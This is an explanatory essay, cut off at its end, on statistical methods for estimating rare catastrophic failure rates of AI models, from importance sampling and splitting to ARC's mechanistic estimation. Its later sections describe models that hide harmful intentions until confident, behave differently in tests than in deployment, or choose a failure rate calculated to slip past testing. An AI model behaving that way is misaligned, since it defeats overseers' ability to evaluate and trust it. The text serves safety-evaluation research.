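The checks that work use outside information. Sampling the original model is the most reliable, because nobody has to guess what B might be. In this example it would also take far fewer samples than waiting for the proposal model to produce B, which would take about 300 million for the same 95 percent chance. But it can only find failures that are common enough to show up in ordinary testing. If B had a probability of 10^-10, the tester would need 30 billion samples from the original model.

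A second proposal model takes fewer resources, but it may miss the same failures as the first, especially if the tester built both from the same examples of harm. A failure that the model chooses for a reason might be a B of this kind, since altering the model could also alter its reasons. Scoring a known failure takes almost no computing, so developers could score every failure that red-teamers or users report. A very large weight would show that the proposal model produces that kind of failure too rarely.

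### A guaranteed bound costs as much as ordinary testing

Testers can limit the weights by drawing some samples from the original model and some from the proposal model, which statisticians call a *defensive mixture*. If a share α of the samples comes from the proposal model and the rest from the original, every output is at least 1 − α times as likely in the mixture as in the original, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a defensive mixture to test control systems such as a car's adaptive cruise control.

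With an even split, no weight can exceed 2, so B can no longer have a weight of 10,000. B now appears once in 20,000 samples, and about 60,000 samples give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. This limit on the weights holds only if the mixing applies to whole outputs. Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at each token, which caps only the ratio for each token. With an even mix, that ratio can reach 2 at each token, so over 100 tokens the weight could in theory reach 2^100, or about 10^30.

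A cap on the weights makes it possible to calculate a genuine upper bound on the failure probability. With confidence 1 − β, Dietrich and colleagues' bound is

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/[3(n − 1)(1 − α)],

where V is the variance of the results in the sample. The last term allows for failures that haven't appeared, and it doesn't shrink when the proposal model gets better. For a thousand samples, an even split and 95 percent confidence, it comes to 1.7 percent. The tester would have an estimate of one in 100,000 and a guaranteed bound of about one in 58. A thousand ordinary tests without a failure would give a bound of 0.3 percent.

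Dietrich and colleagues' bound improves on ordinary testing when failures are common enough to turn up in the tests. In their cruise-control example, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, whereas with ordinary testing it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. But for the engineering assistant's target of one in a hundred billion, the bound's last term alone would require 1.7 trillion samples, compared with 300 billion for the rule of three. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, the risk-assurance company that took part in the research, notes that even with enough samples, the guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions match real ones.

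A lower bound is much easier to establish. The weights are never negative and the estimate averages p, so the chance that it comes out at 20 times p or more is at most 5 percent. If the estimate is one in 100,000, the tester can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true probability is at least one in two million. This holds however badly the tester chose the proposal model. For the engineering assistant, an importance-sampling estimate of one in a billion per project would imply, at the same confidence level, a true rate of at least one in 20 billion, five times the target. An estimate of one in a trillion would not show that the assistant had met the target, because there could still be a failure like B that the proposal model almost never produces.

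## Reaching a rare failure through intermediate steps

Importance sampling makes failures common by altering the model. *Multilevel splitting*, also known as *subset simulation*, leaves the model alone and approaches the failure through a series of milder events, each of which is easy to observe. It requires a *severity score*, a number that measures how close each run came to failing. The tester then takes these steps:

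1. Run the model on 1,000 random inputs and score each run.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them is the first level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Make small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the score that counts as a failure.

In step 3, the tester always accepts a change to an input that is at least as common in the original distribution as the current one, and accepts a change to a rarer input only some of the time. This rule makes the copies approximate a random sample of all inputs that score above the level.

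If S is the score and L₁ to L_K are the levels, ending with failure itself, the failure probability is

P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_(K−1)).

Suppose a run must pass six levels to reach a failure, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each level once it has passed the one before. The probability of failure is then one in a million. Estimating the chance of passing each level with 1,000 runs takes 6,000 runs in total. Each estimate has a typical relative error of 9.5 percent, and if the six errors are independent, they combine to a relative error of about 23 percent in the failure probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same accuracy.

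| Failure probability | Runs with splitting | Typical error | Ordinary runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 10^-6 | 6,000 | 23% | 19 million |
| 10^-9 | 9,000 | 28% | 12 billion |
| 10^-11 | 11,000 | 31% | 1 trillion |

Making the failure ten times rarer adds only 1,000 runs, so even the engineering assistant's target of one in a hundred billion seems within reach if the runs at each level are independent, as the table assumes. But after the first level, all 1,000 runs descend from 100 survivors, so they resemble one another. If each later set of 1,000 is only as informative as 250 independent runs, the error for a one-in-a-million failure rises from 23 to 43 percent. Changing each copy more times makes the copies less alike, but the tester has to run the model after every change. Ten changes per copy would raise the total from 6,000 runs to 51,000.

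The engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001, building on splitting, an idea from 1951. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks such as image classifiers, using the margin by which a wrong answer beat the right one as the score.

If a network can't fail, the levels keep getting closer to failure without ever reaching it, so Webb and colleagues added a stopping rule. Their version stops and reports zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. That zero means the estimate is below the minimum; it doesn't prove that failure is impossible, and it isn't a confidence bound.

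### Prompts that make a model write too much

Splitting is harder to use on language models because there is no obvious way to change a prompt slightly, and no agreed distribution of prompts to start from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) constructs a distribution with a system called RareTrap. The system draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. The tester changes a prompt by changing the numbers. The model under test receives only the finished text, so the method works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

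The team studied two behaviours that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consist almost entirely of repetition. Length is a natural severity score. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens. The next two levels, each reached by a tenth of the previous set, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one such response.

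For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3 percent. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no answer.

All ten open-weight models in the study showed both behaviours. Eshra and colleagues report that RareTrap needs as few as 200 evaluations, but that was only when at least 10 percent of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so splitting was unnecessary. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The tests that used splitting took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs.

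The estimates depend heavily on how RareTrap builds its prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote too much on 54.5 percent of prompts built from its own token space, but on 0.93 percent of those built from the token space of another model, Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues stress that their results are "controlled reference measures" and not estimates of how often these behaviours occur in deployment. A developer can use them to compare two models on the same prompts, but can't multiply them by the number of real queries to forecast failures, because real users don't choose their words this way.

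RareTrap's averages agreed with ordinary sampling in all four configurations where Eshra and colleagues compared the two. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviours, and their lowest estimate for any model was about one in 4,300.

### Changing activations instead of words

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of changing text by making small changes to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The method changes the 512 activations from which the model calculates its next token. The rare event is that one particular token gets the highest logit. The score is that token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

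They tested the method on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the events had probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. They checked the estimates against counts from 4.3 billion ordinary samples per input distribution. That many samples contain only about four instances of a one-in-a-billion event, so the rarest reference values have a typical error of 48 percent.

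Two older methods search for inputs that trigger the event and then apply importance sampling. For the rarest events, they often found no such input and estimated the probability as zero. That is the worst kind of error for a safety claim because it looks like perfect safety. An activation-based method from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events. Splitting gave estimates closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

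To work with activations, the tester needs a formula for how common each combination of activations is. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a formula that fit poorly. The search can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating the results as diagnostic evidence and combining them with tests on real inputs.

### Why the best method depends on the penalty

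To compare these methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a penalty for wrong estimates that stays finite when the estimate is zero. If p is the true probability and x is the estimate, their penalty is the integral

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = x.

The tiny number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. Rescaling the result then makes the penalty for a tenfold overestimate about the same whether the event is common or rare. The exponent α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. A tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times that penalty when α is 2.

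Two imaginary methods show how this can change which one is better.

| Method | Average penalty, α = 1.5 | Average penalty, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high half the time, ten times too low the other half | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Always 20 times too high | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The first method has smaller errors, so it does better when the penalty is symmetric, but the second does better when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because it never underestimates. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal in their experiments. With α at 1.5, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With α at 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better than splitting.

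Ordinary squared error corresponds to α = 0, which penalises overestimates far more than underestimates. This is why it can give a better score to a method that misses failures, as Yang and colleagues found.

For catastrophic choices, α should be above 1.5, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. But an overestimate can cause a system that meets its target to be rejected. If the engineering assistant's true failure rate were one in a trillion, a tenth of its target, an estimate 20 times too high would put the rate at one in 50 billion, which is twice the target.

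### A guided search that found nothing

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also use a score to guide sampling, but without fixed levels. Their method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores. The tester repeats this with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then combines the samples and corrects for the preference. Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small model that writes children's stories, using a score that measured how hard each story was to read.

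Yang and colleagues tried this method on GPT-2 Small to estimate the probability that a particular token appears in a ten-token text. Texts scored higher when the model gave that token a higher probability. Each estimate used 128,000 texts.

| True probability | Estimate | Share of texts containing the token |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 1 in 960 |
| 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 1 in 15,000 |
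| 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | none |
| 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | none |
| 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | none |

The method worked for the two most common tokens but found nothing with a probability below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues warn that such a search can miss an event completely and still pass the standard check for whether it has run long enough.

This was a small test by the developers of a rival method, who didn't adjust the settings for each event, so a search with tuned settings might do better. But they got a similar result when they adapted their own score to another technique, which copies the most promising half-written texts and drops the rest. Over ten events with probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, this technique was slightly less efficient than ordinary sampling. The copies soon came from only a few high-scoring beginnings, so the search lost the variety it needed to find other routes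 to the event.

### A score that rises before the failure

Splitting works only if the score rises before the failure occurs. The trigger version of the engineering assistant fails on one kind of project description in a million. If all other descriptions get about the same score, the top-scoring tenth is no closer to the trigger than the rest, so the tester might as well sample at random.

A score that tracks only some failures can be more misleading. Suppose a model fails gradually on one input in a million, with the score rising beforehand, and suddenly on one in 100,000, where even very similar inputs have ordinary scores. The first 1,000 runs have a 99 percent chance of containing no sudden failure. In that case, the tester keeps the highest-scoring runs and makes small changes to them, but these never lead to a sudden failure, so the estimate is about one in a million, which is 11 times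 too low. In the other 1 percent of cases, a sudden failure survives every selection and its copies multiply, so the estimate is about one in 1,000. As with importance sampling, the average estimate over many attempts is about right, but the estimate from a single attempt will almost certainly be too low.

The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in failure, given its steps so far. Like the ideal proposal model, this score is unavailable in practice, but a tester could train a second model to estimate it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) develops such scores for unfinished text when only the finished text can be judged. Yang and colleagues object that this training needs examples of the failure, which ordinary sampling rarely provides.

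### Scoring a decision to act

An agent either deletes a company's main database or doesn't, so the harm has no intermediate values. If the deletion takes several steps, those steps could serve as levels. The agent might first find an administrator's password, then log in with it, open the database and delete it. A tester could save a copy of the simulated computer whenever an agent completes a step, and continue from that copy many times. However, the estimate only counts failures that pass through every level. It would miss a deletion by an agent that already has permission and so skips the first two steps.

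If a single command would cause the harm, the score could be the probability that the model issues that command next. This seems promising for careless mistakes, because a confusing situation might raise the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand before a more confusing one makes the mistake likely. It may not work for a model that reasons before acting, because the probability could stay near zero until the model concludes that deleting the database serves its aims, and then jump to nearly one.

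The tester could look for earlier signs in the agent's reasoning by having a judge model rate how seriously the agent is considering the harmful action. But splitting keeps the highest-rated runs at every level, including harmless runs that the judge overrated. If the judge badly overrates even one harmless run in a thousand, those runs could fill the later levels.

If a model hides its intentions and behaves perfectly until it is confident of succeeding, the runs closest to catastrophe may look like the best ones, and a tester who keeps the worst-behaved tenth would discard them. For such a model, the tester would do better to score the situation, for example by how much access the agent has and how weak the monitoring appears. Splitting could then reach very rare combinations of high access and weak monitoring with a few thousand runs, but the tester would have to guess correctly which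 conditions would lead the model to act.

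## Estimating failure probability from the model's internals

A tester who uses splitting or importance sampling has to reach the failure at least once, or the estimate comes out as zero. But people often calculate the probability of events they have never seen. For example, they can calculate that six dice all land on six once in 46,656 throws on average without throwing them. The Alignment Research Center similarly hopes to use an AI model's internal structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one.

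### Twenty features at once

Suppose a detector flags the engineering assistant's suggestion as catastrophic only if it scores too high in 20 ways at once. Researchers look inside the assistant for the *features*, or patterns of internal activity, that produce each high score. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs and the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. That is too rare to measure by counting failures. But each feature would be active about a hundred times in 10,000 ordinary inputs, which is enough to estimate the product of the 20 probabilities to within a factor of about 1.6.

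This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If one input in a million activated all 20 features for some shared reason, each feature could still be active on 1 percent of inputs, but the true probability would be at least one in a million, which is 10^34 times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 inputs would have a 99 percent chance of containing no such input, so researchers would have to find the shared cause by examining the model.

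Hilton describes how this approach might expose the model that changes its behaviour in 2032. Testers can't write convincing newspapers from 2032, partly because they don't know who will be president. But they could fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that a tiny share of the articles would pass the model's checks. An algorithm might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. It could do this even if nobody knew what would make each neuron fire. The resulting probability would serve as a warning that the model contains a dangerous branch, which developers could then try to remove. It wouldn't be a forecast for deployment, since real newspapers don't name random presidents.

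### Passing a bell curve through the layers

Each layer of a neural network calculates new numbers from those of the previous layer. The Center treats the model and the detector as one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Center's simplest method describes the inputs with a bell curve in many dimensions, using the average of each number and a measure of how each pair varies together. It then calculates the same statistics for the next layer's numbers, assumes that they also follow a bell curve, and repeats this until it reaches the output.

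Approximating a neuron's output with a bell curve can greatly underestimate the probability of an extreme value. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron is a *ReLU*, a common type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If an output above 3 counts as a catastrophe, the true probability is one in 741, because the output exceeds 3 exactly when the input does. A bell curve with the output's average and standard deviation gives one in 240,000, about 320 times too low.

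The approximation usually improves when a neuron adds up many unrelated numbers, but it is least reliable in the tails, where catastrophes are. Hilton reports that when the Center fitted bell curves to a language model's logits, the curves also failed to capture the tails.

The Center has also considered describing each layer as a sum of independent features. But the usual methods for finding features favour those that explain typical behaviour. They could easily miss a feature for "lethality", which might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. How to make these methods sensitive to such features is still an open question.

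### Two flaws in the layer-by-layer approach

The Center itself considers this approach fundamentally flawed. One flaw is that it loses track of how the network calculated each number.

Suppose h is a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result, 0 or 1, looks like a coin flip. The first layer of a small network calculates h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But h is too complex for the method to capture the connection between x and h(x), so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match.

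A single factor-of-two error would hardly matter, but such errors can multiply. If a network made 20 of these comparisons with 20 different functions, and caused a catastrophe whenever they all matched, it would fail every time, but the estimated probability of failure would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

To get this right, the method would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation and use one coin flip for both. This requires describing all the layers together, which leads to the other flaw. If the description includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, the estimate can be badly wrong for networks that check their own calculations, because the method gives some probability to the failure of checks that never fail. If the description includes only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate can be above zero only if one of those inputs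 causes a catastrophe. The method was meant to avoid having to find such an input.

The Center gives the example of a function that has a 50% chance of containing exactly one trigger among N inputs, and otherwise contains none. If it is too hard to tell which is the case, a sensible estimate of the function's failure rate is 1/(2N). A method that uses only real inputs would generally have to give an estimate of zero. The Center suggests keeping only summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, even if no real distribution could have exactly those values. Its later algorithms track such statistics, though still one layer at a time.

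### The detector has to define catastrophe

These methods need a precise definition of catastrophe, which the detector is meant to provide. The Center says it doesn't know how to build a good enough detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action. That system would have more time than the model had, and it could question the model, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

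A detector that catches only one catastrophe in a hundred could be good enough when estimating from a model's internals, though it would be nearly useless in ordinary testing. If a dangerous model acts catastrophically once in a billion projects, the estimate would be one in a hundred billion. That is too low, but it could still distinguish the model from one that never acts catastrophically. The Center considers even a one-in-a-trillion chance of detection potentially useful. But if the model can find actions that the detector has no chance of recognising, the estimate will be zero however good the mathematics is.

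False alarms are as much a problem here as they are for judges in ordinary testing. If the same detector also wrongly flagged one in ten million harmless suggestions, it would raise 10,000 false alarms for every catastrophe it detected.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to make detectors more robust by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose because they look harmless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

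### Why no method can be accurate for every network

Even with a perfect detector, accurate estimation is at least *NP-hard* in general. This means that a fast, accurate method for every network would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The Center illustrates the barrier with *3-SAT*, a problem about formulas such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

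Each variable is either true or false, and the formula is true if all three bracketed clauses are. A clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of its variables, so each clause rules out four of the 32 possible settings. No setting makes two clauses false, so the formula is true for 20 of the 32 settings, or 62.5 percent. Treating the clauses as independent would give (7/8)^3, or 67 percent, since a random setting makes each clause true with probability 7/8.

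Counting the settings that make a formula true is easy with five variables, but 100 variables have about 10^30 settings, too many to check. If a model acted catastrophically whenever its input made such a formula true, calculating its failure rate accurately would probably be infeasible. We could still make a reasonable guess by treating the clauses as independent. For a formula of 400 random clauses, each with three different variables, this gives (7/8)^400, or about 6 × 10^-24, which is exactly the average over all such formulas.

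Looking at the formula's structure can improve the estimate. Suppose x₁ appears in 20 of the clauses and "not x₁" appears in none. Half of all settings make x₁ true and so satisfy all 20 clauses, which raises the estimate about sevenfold.

A trained network differs from a random one because its weights were selected for a purpose. If training favoured formulas that are often true, an estimate for random formulas could be far too low. The Center replies that the estimate only has to use the information that training used. Training selected these weights with limited computation, so a process using the same amount of computation could in principle account for how they were selected. The Center hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it at each step of training.

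This is a good reply to the claim that NP-hardness makes the project impossible. But it shows only that the relevant information is present during training, and turning that information into a probability could still be much harder than training the model. The reply also requires access to training. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid something this way, an outside assessor who received only the finished weights couldn't find it.

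### The first experiment

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting by estimating how often a tiny transformer gives one particular token the highest logit, a task they took from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In that paper, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared several methods on models with one to four layers, using eight kinds of random text as inputs, including hexadecimal digits, Spanish words and fragments of computer code. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 rare tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times.

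Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then apply importance sampling. The simpler one treats each position in the text separately and samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that have this effect only when they appear together.

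A third method, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle, then considering a blue triangle and a red circle.

Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, this happens once in 100 million inputs, so 65,536 runs would almost certainly not include a case. But those runs would include about 6.5 examples of each unusual value. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 would produce the target token, and this gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. A sorting method avoids checking every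 combination separately.

Both search methods did better than recombination, which did better than fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The simpler search worked better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied considerably between kinds of text.

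### What later work changed

The ranking depended partly on a correction to the estimates. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring rule penalized infinitely. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing the constants a, b and c using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that developers generally wouldn't have these probabilities in practice. When they scored estimates without the correction, the zeros from the search methods counted in full, and recombination became the main rival to their own method, splitting in activation space.

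Recombination tends to overestimate the probability of failure because it can create pairs that the model would produce much more rarely, or never. It chooses the two parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at their extremes.

Wu and Hilton give a reason to keep working on methods that don't search for bad inputs. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, so a search would give an estimate of zero. But anyone who recognises the function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that code as 2^-256. Estimates made without searching could also help in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on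 them, which developers already do. But other estimates could reveal dangers for which nobody has found an example.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activity only to guide sampling. The method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers whose internal activity suggests that the rare event is more likely. It improved estimates on safety-related tasks for both small models and large modern ones, without a proposal model. That makes it more practical today than recombination, but it still works only if sampling reaches the failure.

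### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a *mechanistic* algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can, using about the same amount of computation. The algorithm receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The explanation is meant for the algorithm, and people might not be able to understand it.

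The average squared error of sampling with N runs is the variance of the output divided by N, and the mechanistic algorithm's error must be no larger. An explanation could just contain the answer, so the full version of the principle requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version requires a second algorithm to find the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training itself. The Center thinks doubling the compute used for training would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

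"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the basic rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a network has about a billion possible inputs, an uninformative explanation suggests that its average output is zero, and the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic algorithm should estimate about one in ten million, because it counts those 100 outputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of zero for the rest. If the network always outputs 1, the Center expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, but the algorithm has to be given it. This is a serious weakness for a safety claim, because without that explanation a model that always fails could look almost perfectly safe.

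A method that is only as efficient as sampling wouldn't be enough for the engineering assistant, because checking its target failure rate would take hundreds of billions of ordinary runs. The Center expects to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure to exploit, but it has not shown this.

### Success with random networks

The clearest progress has been on *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which every neuron receives numbers from all the neurons in the previous layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies these networks before training, when their weights are random. Its algorithm starts from the bell-curve method but also tracks *higher-order cumulants*, statistics that measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more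 of them makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised the code.

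The algorithm was especially good at estimating small probabilities. In one test, it estimated how often a number inside a network with four hidden layers would exceed 3. Using as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs, it had an error below 30 percent for probabilities of around one in 570,000. Ordinary sampling would need about six million runs for that accuracy. The algorithm outperformed every other method in the comparison for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million.

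Even here, the algorithm gives an estimate, not a confidence bound. Its guarantee covers the average error over many random networks, not the error for any particular one. The rule of three gives much weaker results, but it holds for any network if the tests are independent and representative.

The Alignment Research Center has also returned to 3-SAT in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which describes algorithms that roughly match or outperform sampling at estimating how many settings make a random formula true. Its methods still do worse than sampling on *permanents*, another kind of sum that is hard to calculate.

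### The distance to a frontier model

| | Random-network test | A frontier model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 300,000, chosen at random | Vastly more, shaped by training |
| Inputs | Random numbers from a bell curve | Real requests, files and web pages |
| Failure | One number exceeds 3 | A harmful action, perhaps after many steps |

Training is the biggest obstacle. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result for random networks to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, from each stage of training to the next, to be much harder. The algorithm can ignore most higher-order statistics in a random network because they are small, but a few could be very important in a trained network, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which to track.

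In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. Such networks are still far from transformers, and Hilton acknowledged that year that the Center had not demonstrated the matching sampling principle in realistic transformers. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good estimates are difficult even for tiny trained networks. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks, beginning with eight hidden layers, the depth at which the Center's own methods start to fail.

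Another problem is that no formula describes real inputs, such as the questions people will ask. The Center is willing to learn about inputs from samples while analysing the model itself mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, but that the world has not been under any such pressure. This seems right for estimating how often users ask for homework help, but less convincing when the inputs come from other AI agents or from people trying to cause a failure.

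An agent's failure can also depend on a long series of outputs and on the programs it runs. Hilton agrees that a useful method would have to handle all of this and calls that ambition scary.

The Center doesn't yet have a general way to find the structure that training creates, or to put it into a form an algorithm can use. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the Center's researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It suggests looking for good examples in simple models of computation, and says continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

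## Whether the estimates hold when the model chooses to fail

The estimates so far treat the failure rate as a fixed property of the model, like the defect rate of a factory. But a model that fails in pursuit of a goal may have a reason to fail in real use and not in a test. Every method of estimating the failure rate depends on at least one assumption that such a model could violate.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Does a goal-directed failure break it? |
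|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use are exchangeable | Every bound based on test results | Yes, if the model's choice depends on a difference between them |
| The tail is smooth | Forecasts from the riskiest test queries | Possibly |
| The proposal model covers every way of failing | Importance sampling | Possibly |
| A graded score rises before the failure | Splitting | Possibly |
| The detector recognises the harmful act | Every method | Possibly |

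Two situations are *exchangeable* if swapping one for the other wouldn't change the probability of any result. If a model's choice depends on whether it is in a test, the assumption that testing and deployment are exchangeable is false by definition. Whether the other four assumptions hold depends on the model and detector, so only experiments can settle this.

### When tests and real use differ

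Suppose a model does harm in only one kind of situation, which makes up almost none of the tests but almost all of real use. The model would pass the tests and fail nearly every time in use. Kaur uses this example to prove that clean tests place no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the assessor adds an assumption linking the model's behavior in tests to its behavior in use. For accidental failures, an assessor can defend that assumption by showing that the test tasks resemble real ones. This is harder for goal-directed failures, because the model may notice differences that the assessor has missed.

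Tests are still useful for a model that behaves strategically if it can't tell them from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an imaginary coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses if it never writes insecure code in testing. A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code on a fixed 1 percent of tasks would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing.

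A strategic assistant could choose a lower rate. Suppose it picks the p that maximises the expected number of insecure programs it gets to write after release:

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p.

The assistant's best rate is one insecure program in 1,001. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs. Doubling the number of tests would halve both the best rate and the number of insecure programs, but the chance of passing would stay at 37 percent. Testing therefore limits the damage even though it often fails to catch the assistant.

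That is little comfort when a single failure is unacceptable. For the engineering assistant, with its million tests and billion projects, the same calculation gives about 1,000 catastrophes if it passes. If it needed to cause only one, its best failure rate would be the worst-case rate calculated earlier, one in 145 million, and it would have a 99 percent chance of passing the tests and then causing at least one catastrophe.

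These results depend heavily on the model's payoffs. The calculation assumes that the coding assistant gains nothing from writing secure code after release. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that if each secure program were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an insecure one, its best policy would be never to write insecure code, because it would lose too much by failing a test. Nobody knows what a real model's payoffs would be, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple games.

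If the assistant can only sometimes be certain whether it is being tested, the value of testing depends on whether it is certain during tests or during use. In one case that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, a misaligned assistant behaves well in every test but may still do harm after release, and more tests make no difference.

### A smooth tail, a complete proposal and a graded score

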